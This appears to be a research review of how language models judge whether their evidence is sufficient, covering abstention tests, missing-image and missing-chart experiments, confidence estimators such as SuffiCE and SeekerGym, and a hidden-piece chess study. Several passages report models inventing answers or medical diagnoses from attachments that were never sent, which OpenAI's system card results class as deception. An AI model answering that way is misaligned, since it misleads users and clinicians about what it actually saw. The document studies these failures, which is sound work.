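Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, found that three small models (3.8 to 8 billion parameters) were much better at abstaining. Each question came with five passages, and in one condition all five were on related subjects but none contained the answer. When instructed to abstain if the context was insufficient, the models answered at most 3% of these questions. The required reply format probably helped, because it made the models choose explicitly between "answer" and "abstain".

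The same models did much worse when one of the five passages supported a false answer. Setiawan replaced the right answer in a passage with another of the same type, such as a different singer's name. The models answered 41.6% of these questions, and 63% of their answers repeated the false answer. By the definition in *Sufficient Context*, the altered passage is sufficient, since it supports a plausible answer. A model that answers from it has correctly classified the passage as sufficient, but its answer is wrong. It could have detected the error only if it could already answer the question correctly without the passage.

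Models have more trouble recognizing that evidence is insufficient when it is vague than when it is irrelevant. *CLADE* (2026) compares pages that don't mention the answer with vague pages that give only its broader category, such as calling a bird a gull when the question asks for the species. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 83.8% of questions when the page didn't mention the answer, but on 55.3% when the page was vague. The rate fell from 45.0% to 18.1% for OLMo 2 and from 75.0% to 43.3% for Granite. When the models answered, they were right 84% to 95% of the time with a page that named the exact answer, but only 46% to 59% of the time with a vague one.

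Some of this difference comes from the questions, because those paired with vague pages drew more wrong guesses even when the models saw no page. *CLADE* therefore measures how much each kind of page raises abstention above the rate with no page. Averaged over the models, a silent page raised abstention by 28.5 percentage points and a vague one by 14.7. Qwen2.5-7B had shown a large raw difference, but after this correction the two kinds of page had almost the same effect on it.

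### Agreement among samples as a passage gets shorter

These studies count answers and abstentions, while van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, measured confidence as he shortened the evidence. He tested OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on 400 SQuAD passages with one question each, giving it the full passage, the first 50%, 30% or 10% of it, or nothing. The model answered each question ten times at each of the five levels, in one to three words. Confidence was the agreement among the ten answers, not token or verbalised confidence.

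In a subset of 148 questions that depended strongly on the passage, accuracy across samples fell to 0.05 as the text was removed. Agreement, the share of samples that gave the most common answer, was still 0.52.

The way van Buuren selected the subset affects both numbers. He kept a question only if the full passage raised accuracy by at least 0.6, so accuracy without the passage could not be above 0.4. This makes the drop in accuracy larger than it would be in a random sample of questions. He also required an entropy of at least 0.5 without the passage, which rules out any question where nine or ten of the ten samples agreed. That limits agreement to 0.8 and removes the cases of greatest overconfidence. Agreement among ten samples also can't fall below 0.1, even if all ten differ, but that explains little of a gap of 0.47.

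The most troubling excluded cases are the 41 questions, out of 400, that the model always answered correctly with the full passage and always incorrectly without it. For each, its ten answers without the passage had agreement at or near 1 and entropy at or near zero, so neither score indicated a problem. One of these questions asks what "AFC" stands for. The passage is about American football, so the expected answer is American Football Conference. Without the passage, the model answered Asian Football Confederation, which is also a correct expansion. Removing the passage changed what the question meant, and the model's answers gave no sign that it had considered another meaning.

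van Buuren argues that entropy responds to missing information better than agreement does, but the difference is small. With half of each passage, entropy explained 24% of the variation in accuracy across the full sample, and agreement explained 19%.

### Removing the right option

Tahermazandarani and colleagues measured stated confidence and token confidence on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They first added warnings to the prompt, the strongest of which said the information might be insufficient to diagnose with certainty. Stated confidence hardly changed. GPT-4o's fell from 91% to 90%, and GPT-4o mini's fell the most, from 90% to 86%. The warnings removed nothing from the questions and accuracy stayed about the same, so lowering confidence would not generally have improved calibration, and GPT-5 was already slightly underconfident. The researchers nevertheless see the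 result as a failure to respond to uncertainty.

In a second test, they replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted any other choice as an error. The last column gives the share of all replies that were wrong but had a stated confidence above about 80%.

| Model | Accuracy, original options | Stated confidence, original options | Abstained, right option removed | Stated confidence, right option removed | Token confidence, right option removed | Confident errors |
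|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 0.81 | 19% | 0.69 | not available | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 0.91 | 38% | 0.86 | 0.88 | 43% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71% | 0.90 | 37% | 0.87 | 0.91 | 42% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75% | 0.91 | 16% | 0.97 | 0.28 | 83% |
| Mistral-7B | 50% | 0.99 | 24% | 1.00 | 0.66 | 76% |

GPT-5 abstained less often than GPT-4o but made far fewer confident errors, because its stated confidence dropped by 12 percentage points. Counting only abstentions would have ranked GPT-4o higher. Llama-3-8B stated 97% confidence on average, but its token confidence was only 0.28. The minimum for the most probable of four options is 0.25, so its token probabilities were spread almost evenly. Tahermazandarani and colleagues report token confidence only for the altered questions, so it is unclear whether removing the right option lowered it.

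The figures for Llama-3-8B are also slightly inconsistent. The model reportedly chose a wrong option in 79.8% of replies, but its rate of confident errors is higher, at 82.8%. Abstentions and wrong options add up to only 95.4% of replies, so the rest may have been unreadable and counted as errors in one figure but not the other.

Removing the correct option from a question can't show how confidence responds to missing evidence, because the patient's symptoms, or whatever else the question describes, are all still there. The information is still enough to work out the right answer, even though that answer isn't listed, so it is false to claim, as the replacement option does, that the information is insufficient. The test shows whether a model can reject every listed answer and whether its confidence falls when none fits, much like the "none of the above" test by Kadavath and colleagues.

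The abstention rates also have no baseline, because the original questions had no option to abstain. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, show how much a baseline matters. They wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research papers and included the option "I abstain from answering" in every question. Each question had two versions, one with the right answer among the options and one with a fourth wrong answer in its place. Eight recent models answered each version three times at high reasoning effort, without seeing the papers.

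Removing the right answer raised abstention by an average of only 5 percentage points. The largest increases, and the only two that were statistically clear, were 11.1 points for ChatGPT Astra and 10.8 for Claude Fable 5.1. ChatGPT Astra abstained on about 74% of the questions with no right answer, but it also abstained on 63% of the questions that had one, so its high rate is not good evidence that it detected the missing answers. ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained when the right answer was present. The average effect may be small because the models had seldom learned the findings, and a model that hasn't learned the answer can't detect that it is missing from the list.

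### Clues that arrive one at a time

In a conversation, evidence arrives over several turns. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, had four open models guess an answer after each new clue and measured their confidence in every guess. In one game, GUESS, the answer is a city and the clues give facts such as its continent and climate. The clues were fixed in advance, so the models didn't choose what to ask.

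The researchers compared two forms of stated confidence, agreement among samples, P(True), and a new score called P(Sufficient). For P(Sufficient), they ask the model whether the information so far is enough to conclude that the answer is exactly its guess. The score is the probability that the model replies "A", for yes. It rates a guess the model has already made, so it differs from sufficiency confidence in the sense of a judgement made before answering. But it should stay low for a lucky guess while other cities still fit the clues.

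Their measure of calibration, InfoECE, works like ECE but groups guesses by how far through the conversation they came instead of by confidence, and gives every group equal weight. They also computed Kendall's τ, which is 1 if confidence rises at every turn and 0 if it has no overall trend. These are the results for the two larger models on GUESS, where Llama-3.1-70B was right 19% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B 16%:

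| Score | InfoECE, Llama | τ, Llama | InfoECE, Qwen | τ, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Stated after reasoning | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| P(True) | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| P(Sufficient) | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.84 |

Most of the scores were far too high. Qwen's stated confidence after reasoning usually rose as the clues came in, but it badly overstated the chance of success. P(Sufficient) did much better on both measures in this game, but its advantage was smaller or absent elsewhere. On GRACE, a set of quiz questions whose clues become easier, Qwen2.5-72B had an InfoECE of 0.33 with P(Sufficient) and 0.32 with either P(True) or agreement among samples.

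Confidence could also rise simply because the conversation gets longer. To check this, Zhang and colleagues replaced the latest clue with one that added no information, such as the fact that the city has people living in it. Qwen2.5-72B's P(True) rose from 52% to 67% after an empty clue and to 81% after a real one, so about half of the increase occurred without new information. Llama-3.1-70B's P(Sufficient) fell from 14% to 3% after an empty clue and rose to 28% after a real one.

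The strangeness of an empty clue may have caused that fall. Zhang and colleagues take it as evidence that P(Sufficient) tracks information, but an empty clue removes no information, so a score that tracked only information would have stayed at 14%. Qwen2.5-72B's P(Sufficient) even fell slightly more after a real clue (from 65% to 52%) than after an empty one (to 53%).

The format of the clues can also affect P(Sufficient). When Zhang and colleagues replaced the conversation with a short summary of the same clues, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on average, but Qwen2.5-7B's P(Sufficient) in a game of twenty questions dropped from 63% to 13%. Kim and Kang had found that token confidence depends on the text before the answer, and P(Sufficient) has the same weakness, even though it was designed to measure whether the information is sufficient.

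### Training a model on incomplete evidence

Li and colleagues varied the evidence more systematically and trained the confidence score on the results. Their method, Sufficiency Confidence Estimation (SuffiCE), starts with a prompt that shows the model a question and some of the evidence and tells it not to answer yet. The model must reply A if the information is sufficient to answer correctly, or S to seek more. Its confidence is the probability of A from a softmax over the logits of those two letters. Before any training, this probability is the base score.

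For each evidence state, Li and colleagues had an unchanged copy of the model generate ten answers and used its success rate as the training target. They trained small adjustments to the model with the same kind of loss as in pretraining, so the best confidence to give was the true success rate. They did not tell the model which pieces of evidence were missing, so it had to judge from the content.

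The experiments used three datasets. The first has 200 hospital admissions of patients with appendicitis or one of three other abdominal diseases, and the model chooses among the four. The second has 209 exam-style cases that require a diagnosis in the model's own words. In both, the model always saw the patient's history, with or without the physical examination, imaging and other tests. The third has 280 MuSiQue questions that each depend on three paragraphs. As in the Senate question, unhelpful paragraphs replaced the ones withheld, so the number of paragraphs did not reveal how much evidence was missing.

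The results below are for Qwen3.8-27B. The Brier score here compares confidence with the success rate over ten answers, so it isn't comparable with Brier scores for single answers. The change correlation measures whether confidence rises more when added evidence raises the success rate more.

| Score | Hospital: Brier | AUROC | Change correlation | MuSiQue: Brier | AUROC | Change correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
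| Base score | 0.127 | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.182 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Stated confidence | 0.112 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.203 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| Base score with Platt scaling | 0.099 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.123 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| SuffiCE | 0.080 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.092 | 0.83 | 0.72 |

Stated confidence is the probability a model gives, when prompted, that it would answer correctly without seeking more information. Its Brier score was better than the base score's on all three datasets for Kimi K2.6 and worse on all three for Qwen3.5-4B.

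Platt scaling accounts for 0.028 of the 0.047 reduction in Brier score on the hospital cases and 0.059 of the 0.090 reduction on MuSiQue, so much of the base score's error came from its overall level. Platt scaling left AUROC unchanged, as expected, while SuffiCE improved the ranking and also followed changes in evidence more closely, especially on MuSiQue.

MuSiQue includes chain questions, in which each paragraph supplies what is needed to look up the next fact. When the first two paragraphs were present and the last was missing, the average base score was 0.71, although the model was right only 6% of the time. The average SuffiCE score was 0.16. The base score rose with every useful paragraph, even though getting the answer right depended almost entirely on the last one.

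The base score can be erratic on individual questions. In the question about the Republicans and the Senate, Qwen3.5-9B's base score fell from 0.50 to 0.11 when the paragraph giving the date was added, even though the number of correct answers rose from none out of ten to two. Another question asks when the people who first brought slaves to New York reached the country where *The Lord of the Rings* was filmed. With paragraphs identifying the Dutch and New Zealand but not the date, the base score was 0.98, though all ten answers were wrong. SuffiCE gave 0.16 with the same paragraphs and 0.34 with the full evidence, when three of the ten answers were right.

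However, this skill may be easy to learn on MuSiQue, because an estimator could do well by checking whether any paragraph supplies the last fact the question asks for. In clinical cases, the decisive test differs from patient to patient, and the gains in change correlation were generally smaller.

The newborn with Hirschsprung disease is one of the exam-style cases. These are Qwen3.5-9B's scores as the evidence changes:

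| Evidence shown | Success rate | Base score | SuffiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| History, physical examination | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| History, X-ray | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| History, X-ray, biopsy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The baby's history describes green vomit, a swollen abdomen and no first stool. The base score is already 0.96 with the history alone, so it can barely rise when the biopsy is added. A system that answers at a confidence of 0.8 or more would diagnose the baby from the history and be wrong four times out of five. With SuffiCE, it would continue gathering evidence after the physical examination and the X-ray, and answer once it had the biopsy.

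SuffiCE's score of 0.50 for the history alone is probably too high. Only two of ten answers were right, and a true success rate of 0.5 would produce two or fewer only about 5% of the time. But the difference between two and four right answers could easily be chance, so there is little reason to expect the score to rise between the first state and the next two.

Training on incomplete evidence states made a large difference on the hospital cases. SuffiCE, which included them, reached a Brier score of 0.098. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B for the same number of steps on complete evidence only, it scored 0.130, slightly worse than the untrained base model's 0.124.

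### Moving to new cases

A hospital would want such an estimator to work on patients unlike those in the training data. Li and colleagues tested whether it does by training Qwen3.5-9B on one clinical dataset and scoring it on the other.

| Training and test data | Brier | AUROC | Change correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam cases, no training | 0.268 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Exam cases, trained on hospital cases | 0.189 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
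| Exam cases, trained on exam cases | 0.107 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Hospital cases, no training | 0.124 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Hospital cases, trained on exam cases | 0.167 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Hospital cases, trained on hospital cases | 0.098 | 0.82 | 0.39 |

The ability to rank evidence states carried over partly in both directions, but calibration did not carry over reliably. The estimator trained on exam cases ranked the hospital states better than the untrained model did, but its Brier score was worse because its confidence estimates were too low. The hospital could probably correct much of this by fitting Platt scaling on some of its own cases with known correct diagnoses. Both datasets are clinical, so the test doesn't show whether an estimator trained on patient cases would detect a missing paragraph in a question about historical events.

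One model can estimate how likely another is to answer correctly. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B to predict how often Kimi K2.6 would be right, without showing it Kimi's answers. Its Brier score matched or beat that of Kimi's own trained estimate on all three datasets, while the 4-billion-parameter Qwen did clearly worse. The larger Qwen had learned mostly about the evidence and the difficulty of the question, which any sufficiently capable reader could judge. A company could therefore pair a commercial model whose logits are unavailable with an open model that decides when the evidence is sufficient, as long as the company could collect enough graded answers to train on.

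## Whether models notice a gap that nothing in the prompt points to

In most experiments that withhold evidence, researchers ask the model whether it has enough information or give it an explicit way to abstain. Chatbot users rarely do either. If a doctor asks what a scan shows and the upload fails, the model has to notice on its own that there is no scan.

### Questions about missing images

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested whether models notice that an image is missing. It used 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories ranging from medicine to geography, and sent each one without its image and without further instructions. One question is about the type of fracture visible in "this chest X-ray". GPT-5 judged the replies and flagged any that mentioned the missing image or expressed doubt. The mirage rate is the share of replies it did not flag.

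All the models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, had high mirage rates. On average they answered more than 60% of the questions without any sign of doubt, and newer versions of a model sometimes did so more often than older ones. Adding instructions like those researchers use in evaluations raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

These gaps should be easy to spot because anyone can see that a message has no picture attached, whereas noticing that the newborn's notes lacked a biopsy took medical training.

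In a further test, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, including a photo of a mole, a heart trace and a brain scan. They repeated each request 200 times. The prompt falsely stated that there was one attachment, which makes this a harsher test than an ordinary failed upload. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases were more common in total and included heart attacks and melanoma. The diagnoses varied from run to run, so comparing several samples could have revealed uncertainty that a single reply did not. That check would not have worked on the "AFC" question, where the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

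A missing image doesn't always make a question unanswerable. Asadi and colleagues also ran standard tests of image understanding with and without the images. These are the results for two of the models on three tests:

| Test | GPT-5.1, with images | GPT-5.1, without | Gemini 3 Pro, with images | Gemini 3 Pro, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 76% | 48% | 81% | 45% |
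| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 66% | 44% | 78% | 38% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 62% | 44% | 69% | 32% |

Random guessing would get about 20% to 25%, so the text of the questions reveals a lot about the answers. A text-only model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 100,000 chest X-ray questions without the X-rays, beat both the leading image models and the average radiologist on new questions from the same source.

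Across four models and six tests, accuracy without images averaged 70% to 80% of accuracy with them. That figure understates how much the images help because it includes lucky guesses. One of the six tests consists of yes/no questions, and random guessing would get about half of those right.

### Failing to abstain and being overconfident

GPT-5.1 answered 48% of the MMMU-Pro questions correctly without seeing the images. If it had answered every question and stated 48% confidence each time, it would have been perfectly calibrated despite failing to abstain. If it had stated 95% confidence instead, it would have been overconfident by 47 percentage points.

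The difference matters to a system that acts on confidence. With the earlier costs of 1 for a doctor's review and 5 for acting on a wrong answer, acting on answers that are right 48% of the time costs 2.6 on average, more than a review. A system with a confidence threshold of 0.8 sends these answers to the doctor if the model states 48%, but acts on all of them if it states 95%.

The mirage rate falls between the two concepts. It leaves out answers that express doubt, so it counts only some failures to abstain. But Asadi and colleagues did not ask models how confident they were, and a model that answers without hedging might still report low confidence if asked.

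They did test a prompt that mentions the gap, telling GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asking for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three tests in the table. They conclude that the model works in two different ways, and that when it behaves as though the image were there, it uses clues in the question that it doesn't use when told to guess. The added instruction also asked the model to give a reason for its choice, which may have contributed to the drop. Still, mentioning the gap changed the answers, which suggests that the model had not fully accounted for the missing image before.

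### OpenAI's missing-image test

OpenAI has run a similar test on several of its models using CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. It removes all the charts and measures how often a model answers anyway. In a second test, the questions require a web search, but the search tool returns only errors. OpenAI classes unfounded answers in both tests as deception. The first two rows below come from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and the last two from its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2.

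| Model | Missing chart | Broken search tool |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87% | 61% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 9% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34% | 9% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 54% or 89% | 9% |

The large improvement from o3 to GPT-5 followed training aimed at this problem. OpenAI removed important content from some training requests, disabled tools in others, and rewarded the model for reporting that it could not do the task.

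Much of the improvement on missing charts was gone two versions later. GPT-5.2 answered 89% of the questions when the prompt had strict output requirements, such as "Only output an integer", and 54% when the requirements were looser. OpenAI attributes the high rate partly to the strict requirements, saying the model prioritized following the format over abstaining. But GPT-5.1 answered 34% under either kind of requirement, so a strict format doesn't always make a model less likely to abstain. The strict requirements also can't explain the whole increase, because the rate rose to 54% even with looser ones. The rise from 9% to 34% between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 is harder to interpret because the first system card doesn't report results separately for the two kinds of prompt.

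The 89% figure is also poor evidence of overconfidence, because a model allowed to output only an integer cannot express any uncertainty it has.

The results for the broken search tool suggest that a visible sign of the gap helps. In that test the model sees an error message, whereas with a missing chart it sees only a question that refers to the chart. GPT-5.2 made up answers in 9% of the cases with error messages and at least 54% of those with missing charts. However, the two tests also differ in other ways, and a visible sign isn't always enough, since o3 failed 61% of the time despite the error messages.

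### Questions that leave something out

A request can also lack information without referring to a missing file. AbstentionBench, a test by Kirichenko and colleagues, asks models questions that are underspecified, badly posed or impossible to answer. OpenAI reports that o3 abstained on 44% of these questions and GPT-5 Thinking on 53%.

The model that had almost stopped answering questions about missing charts still answered nearly half of the questions on which it should have abstained. It had been trained on requests with content removed, much as the missing-chart test removes charts. Learning to detect that kind of gap seems to have helped it only a little with other kinds. The score also lacks a baseline, since a model that abstained on every question would get 100%.

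A model can also get worse at asking for missing information while one of its test scores improves. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports results on HealthBench, which grades replies in 5,000 realistic health conversations. GPT-5.4 scored slightly lower than GPT-5.2 on the full test (62.6% against 63.3%) but higher on the version limited to criteria that doctors agreed on (96.6% against 94.5%). On those criteria, GPT-5.4 asked for much less context, which made its replies more precise when the user had already given enough information but worse when something might be missing.

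Anthropic tests whether models invent material they never received, which it calls input hallucination. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of test results for Claude Mythos Preview, describes 500 prompts with missing attachments or unfilled placeholders. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are two configurations of one model, states that this model is less likely than earlier ones to hallucinate inputs. On factual questions without documents, however, it abstained less often than Claude Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. A model can therefore become better at noticing a missing attachment while also becoming more willing to answer when it may lack the knowledge.

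OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra fills in routine gaps from context and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome. That would be the right behaviour, but OpenAI is describing its own product, and users can't tell from this description how often the model misses a gap.

To ask a useful question, a model has to notice that something is missing and work out what it is. A test that only counts abstentions would give full credit to a model that, in the appendicitis case, correctly judged the notes insufficient but then asked about the patient's diet instead of the scan.

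### Estimating how much is still missing

*SeekerGym* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can estimate how much information they have yet to find. Each task uses a document that covers its subject thoroughly, either one of 120 Wikipedia articles or one of 80 machine learning survey papers. The articles average 46 passages and the papers 103. The model sees only the abstract and must search for the passages.

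The model can make up to ten queries in each of ten rounds. The search converts the query and every passage into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and returns all passages whose cosine similarity to the query is above 0.65. A vague query may return nothing. The completeness of the search is the fraction of the document's passages that the model finds.

When the prompt listed the passages found so far, the best model found 42.5% of the Wikipedia passages and 29.2% of those in the survey papers. Kim and colleagues also tried giving the models an outline of the document with a marker wherever a passage was missing. On Wikipedia, this raised the share found from 41.0% to 57.6% for Qwen3-235B and from 38.5% to 52.8% for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Part of the gain may come from other information in the outline, such as the total number of passages and their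 order, rather than the markers.

Kim and colleagues tested the models' estimates on random subsets of each document's passages, ranging from almost none to all of them, rather than on the results of the models' own searches. This way, every model judged the same collections. They gave each model the topic, the abstract, the collected passages and their number, and asked what fraction of the document the passages made up. They also told it to consider any obvious missing coverage, so the prompt indicated that something might be missing, but not how much.

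One measure of the estimates is R-squared, which compares their squared error with that of a constant guess at the average:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \hat s_i)^2}{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}$$

Here $s_i$ is the true share of the passages in collection $i$, $\hat s_i$ is the model's estimate, and $\bar s$ is the average true share. A perfect estimator scores 1 and the constant guess scores 0. The half-width in the table is the margin needed on each side of an estimate to include the true share 90% of the time.

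| Model | R-squared, Wikipedia | Half-width, Wikipedia | R-squared, surveys | Half-width, surveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.13 | 0.51 | −0.21 | 0.53 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | −0.38 | 0.57 | −0.35 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.53 | 0.56 | −0.43 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.55 | 0.74 | −1.41 | 0.72 |

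Four of the six models did worse than the constant guess on both sets of documents. Gemini 2.0 Flash's squared error was about two and a half times that of the constant guess, and it often rated a collection as nearly complete when most of the passages were missing. None of these is a leading model of 2026, so newer models may do better.

An estimate with a negative R-squared can still be useful. As with the Brier score, an estimator can rank collections well but have a large squared error if its estimates are consistently too high. Qwen3-235B overestimated how complete the collections in the middle were, but its estimates carried some information because it recognised nearly complete collections accurately.

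All six models tended to overestimate how much of a collection they had when they had almost none of it. Some of this is unavoidable, because an estimate can't go below zero, so any error near zero has to be upward. GPT-4o mini also made the opposite error, rarely rating a collection as nearly complete even when it was. A score that responds too weakly to the evidence produces both errors, just as it produces the hard-easy effect in stated confidence. That doesn't explain Gemini 2.0 Flash's estimates, which were often near the top of the scale when the true share was near the bottom.

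The number of passages in the prompt makes the task easier, because a model only has to guess how long the document is. A typical article in the Wikipedia set has 46 passages, and half of the articles have between 39 and 54. Someone who knew the typical length could ignore the content and estimate the share collected by dividing the number of collected passages by 46 and capping the result at 1. For articles in that middle half, the estimate would never be off by more than about 0.15. The models did not know the typical length, but even the best of them was much less accurate than this simple calculation.

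### What the conformal correction adds

Kim and colleagues obtained the half-widths by conformal prediction, a method that turns any estimate into an interval with a guaranteed success rate. They set aside half of the collections, 297 for Wikipedia, and computed the absolute error of the model's estimate on each. They then sorted the errors and took as the half-width $w$ the one with rank

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

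where $n$ is the number of collections set aside and $\alpha$ is the acceptable rate of failure. With $n = 297$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is the 269th smallest error. The interval for a new collection runs from $\hat s - w$ to $\hat s + w$.

The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new collection comes from the same source as the 297, its error is equally likely to take any of the 298 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no larger than the 269th smallest of the original errors is therefore at least 269/298, or just over 90%. This holds however good or bad the estimator is, though a poor one produces a wider interval.

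With a half-width of 0.38, a user learns very little from the estimate. Suppose gpt-oss-120b has 20 passages and estimates that they make up half of the article. The interval for the true share runs from 0.12 to 0.88, so anywhere from 3 to more than 140 passages could be missing. If it estimates 0.9, the interval runs from 0.52 to 1, so the search has probably found more than half.

The true shares were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, so someone who always guessed 0.5 would be within 0.45 of the truth 90% of the time. Only gpt-oss-120b had a half-width smaller than 0.45. The other five models had wider intervals than this constant guess, which ignores the passages.

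Kim and colleagues propose that an agent should stop searching once the lower end of its interval reaches a level chosen by the user. With a half-width of 0.38, the lower end can't exceed 0.62, even if the model is certain that it has found everything. A user who wanted at least 80% of the information would never get a signal to stop. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the lower end can't exceed 0.26.

Some of this width comes from the form of the correction, which adds the same margin above and below every estimate. If a model always overestimated by exactly 0.3, subtracting 0.3 would correct every estimate, but this method would leave the estimates unchanged and add a margin of 0.3 on each side. Fitting a correction such as Platt scaling first could narrow the intervals for models with a consistent bias.

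The guarantee also holds only on average across all the collections, so the intervals can include the true share more than 90% of the time for some collections and much less often for others. Every model overestimated when it had almost nothing, so the intervals probably fail most often in those cases, where a wrong signal to stop would do the most harm. The guarantee also may not hold for a model's own searches, because a search tends to find the easy passages first, while the test collections were random. Kim and colleagues point out this limit and have not yet tested the stopping rule in a live search.

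### A hidden piece in a game of chess

In the image tests, nothing in the prompt pointed to the gap, and nobody asked the model how confident it was. By contrast, in *Confident at the moment of action*, Joshi (2026) had models play a chess variant in which they knew a fact was hidden from them, and asked them for probabilities on every turn.

In this variant, a player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece, which is the king at first. From the fourth turn, a player can secretly transfer royal status to another piece, and can do so again after 15 more moves. On every turn, the model chose a move and listed the squares where the opponent's royal piece might be, with a probability for each. The software recorded the true location, so Joshi could score the probabilities afterwards. The opponent was always the same simple chess program.

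Most of the games used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the model with the worst score in *Confidence Bench*. When it captured a piece that it had given more than a 50% chance of being the royal one, it was right 1 time out of 62 (0 of 22 in the first batch of games and 1 of 40 in the second). In the first batch, its Brier score over all captures was 0.1445, worse than the 0.0203 it would have scored by spreading the probability evenly over the opponent's remaining pieces.

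The figure of 1 in 62 understates how good the model's beliefs were overall, because players capture the pieces they can reach, and a piece within reach is less likely to be the hidden royal one. Suppose a model gives some piece a 60% chance of being royal on each of 100 turns and is right on 60 of them, which is perfect calibration. If the royal piece is usually out of reach, nearly all the captures will come from the 40 turns on which the model was wrong, and its success rate on captures will be close to zero. A careful player would lower the probability for any piece that was easy to take, so the low rate is still partly the model's error. Capturing the royal piece also ends the game, so each game can contribute only one correct capture but any number of wrong ones.

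Joshi also scored the probabilities on every turn, whether or not the model captured anything, which removes this selection. He left out the opening moves, when the rules guarantee that the king is still the royal piece. The model's Brier score was still worse than that of an even spread, by 0.059 in the first batch and 0.070 in the second. This result is much less dramatic than the captures, but it is better evidence of overconfidence.

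The task may have been close to impossible. The opponent's transfers came at nearly random times, and no method that Joshi tried, including a program with full access to the state of the game, reliably beat spreading probability evenly across the pieces. But that doesn't justify high confidence, because a player who can't tell which of ten pieces is royal should give each about 10%.

The result may not show a special weakness with hidden information, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is badly calibrated on ordinary questions too. Joshi replies that a generally overconfident model would do badly everywhere, whereas about 99% of this model's excess Brier score on captures came from the high-confidence ones. That argument is weak because the Brier score squares the error, so almost any overconfident model's excess error will be concentrated in its most confident mistakes.

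The other models did better on the same measure, but with very few captures:

| Model | Correct captures above 50% confidence | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 of 62 | 0.3% to 9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 14 | 4% to 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7 of 24 | 15% to 49% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, longer output limit | 4 of 10 | 17% to 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 8 | 22% to 79% |

Joshi warns that most of the differences between neighbouring rows could be due to chance. Letting Gemini 3 Flash reason longer changed its rate by 11 percentage points, almost as much as the difference between its rate and GPT-5 mini's.

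Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's moves often had little to do with its stated beliefs. On turns when it named at least two squares where the royal piece might be, 74% of its captures were on a square it had not named. In one game, it gave 70% to one square and 20% to another, then captured a piece on a third square for ordinary tactical reasons. That piece happened to be the royal one, and the model won.

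## Problems in measuring calibration on judgements of completeness

Judgements of completeness are harder to check than ordinary forecasts because few real tasks come with a list of everything relevant. A forecaster can check a 70% forecast of rain by counting how often it rained on many such days, but checking a model's estimate that it has 70% of the relevant information requires that list. Researchers therefore write one themselves or remove facts from answerable questions. Both methods introduce errors that the usual measures of calibration can hide.

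### No complete list to check against

In SeekerGym, Kim and colleagues let one document stand for everything relevant to its topic. Suppose an article has 40 passages and an agent has found 20 of them. It estimates that it has half of the information. Whether that is a good estimate depends on whether the article is a good list:

| What a correct list would contain | Share found | Error of the 50% estimate |
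|---|---|---|
| The article's 40 passages | 20 of 40 | none |
| Those 40 and 20 more that the article omits | 20 of 60 | 17 points too high |
| 30 of the 40, because 10 that the agent skipped are trivia | 20 of 30 | 17 points too low |

The measurement also depends on the rule for what counts as found. One query in SeekerGym asked for the acceleration time and weight of a Maserati MC12, and the best passage had a similarity of 0.697 to the query. A cut-off of 0.60 returns that passage and two less relevant ones, 0.65 returns only that passage, and 0.70 returns nothing. Kim and colleagues chose 0.65 after trying all three with one model.

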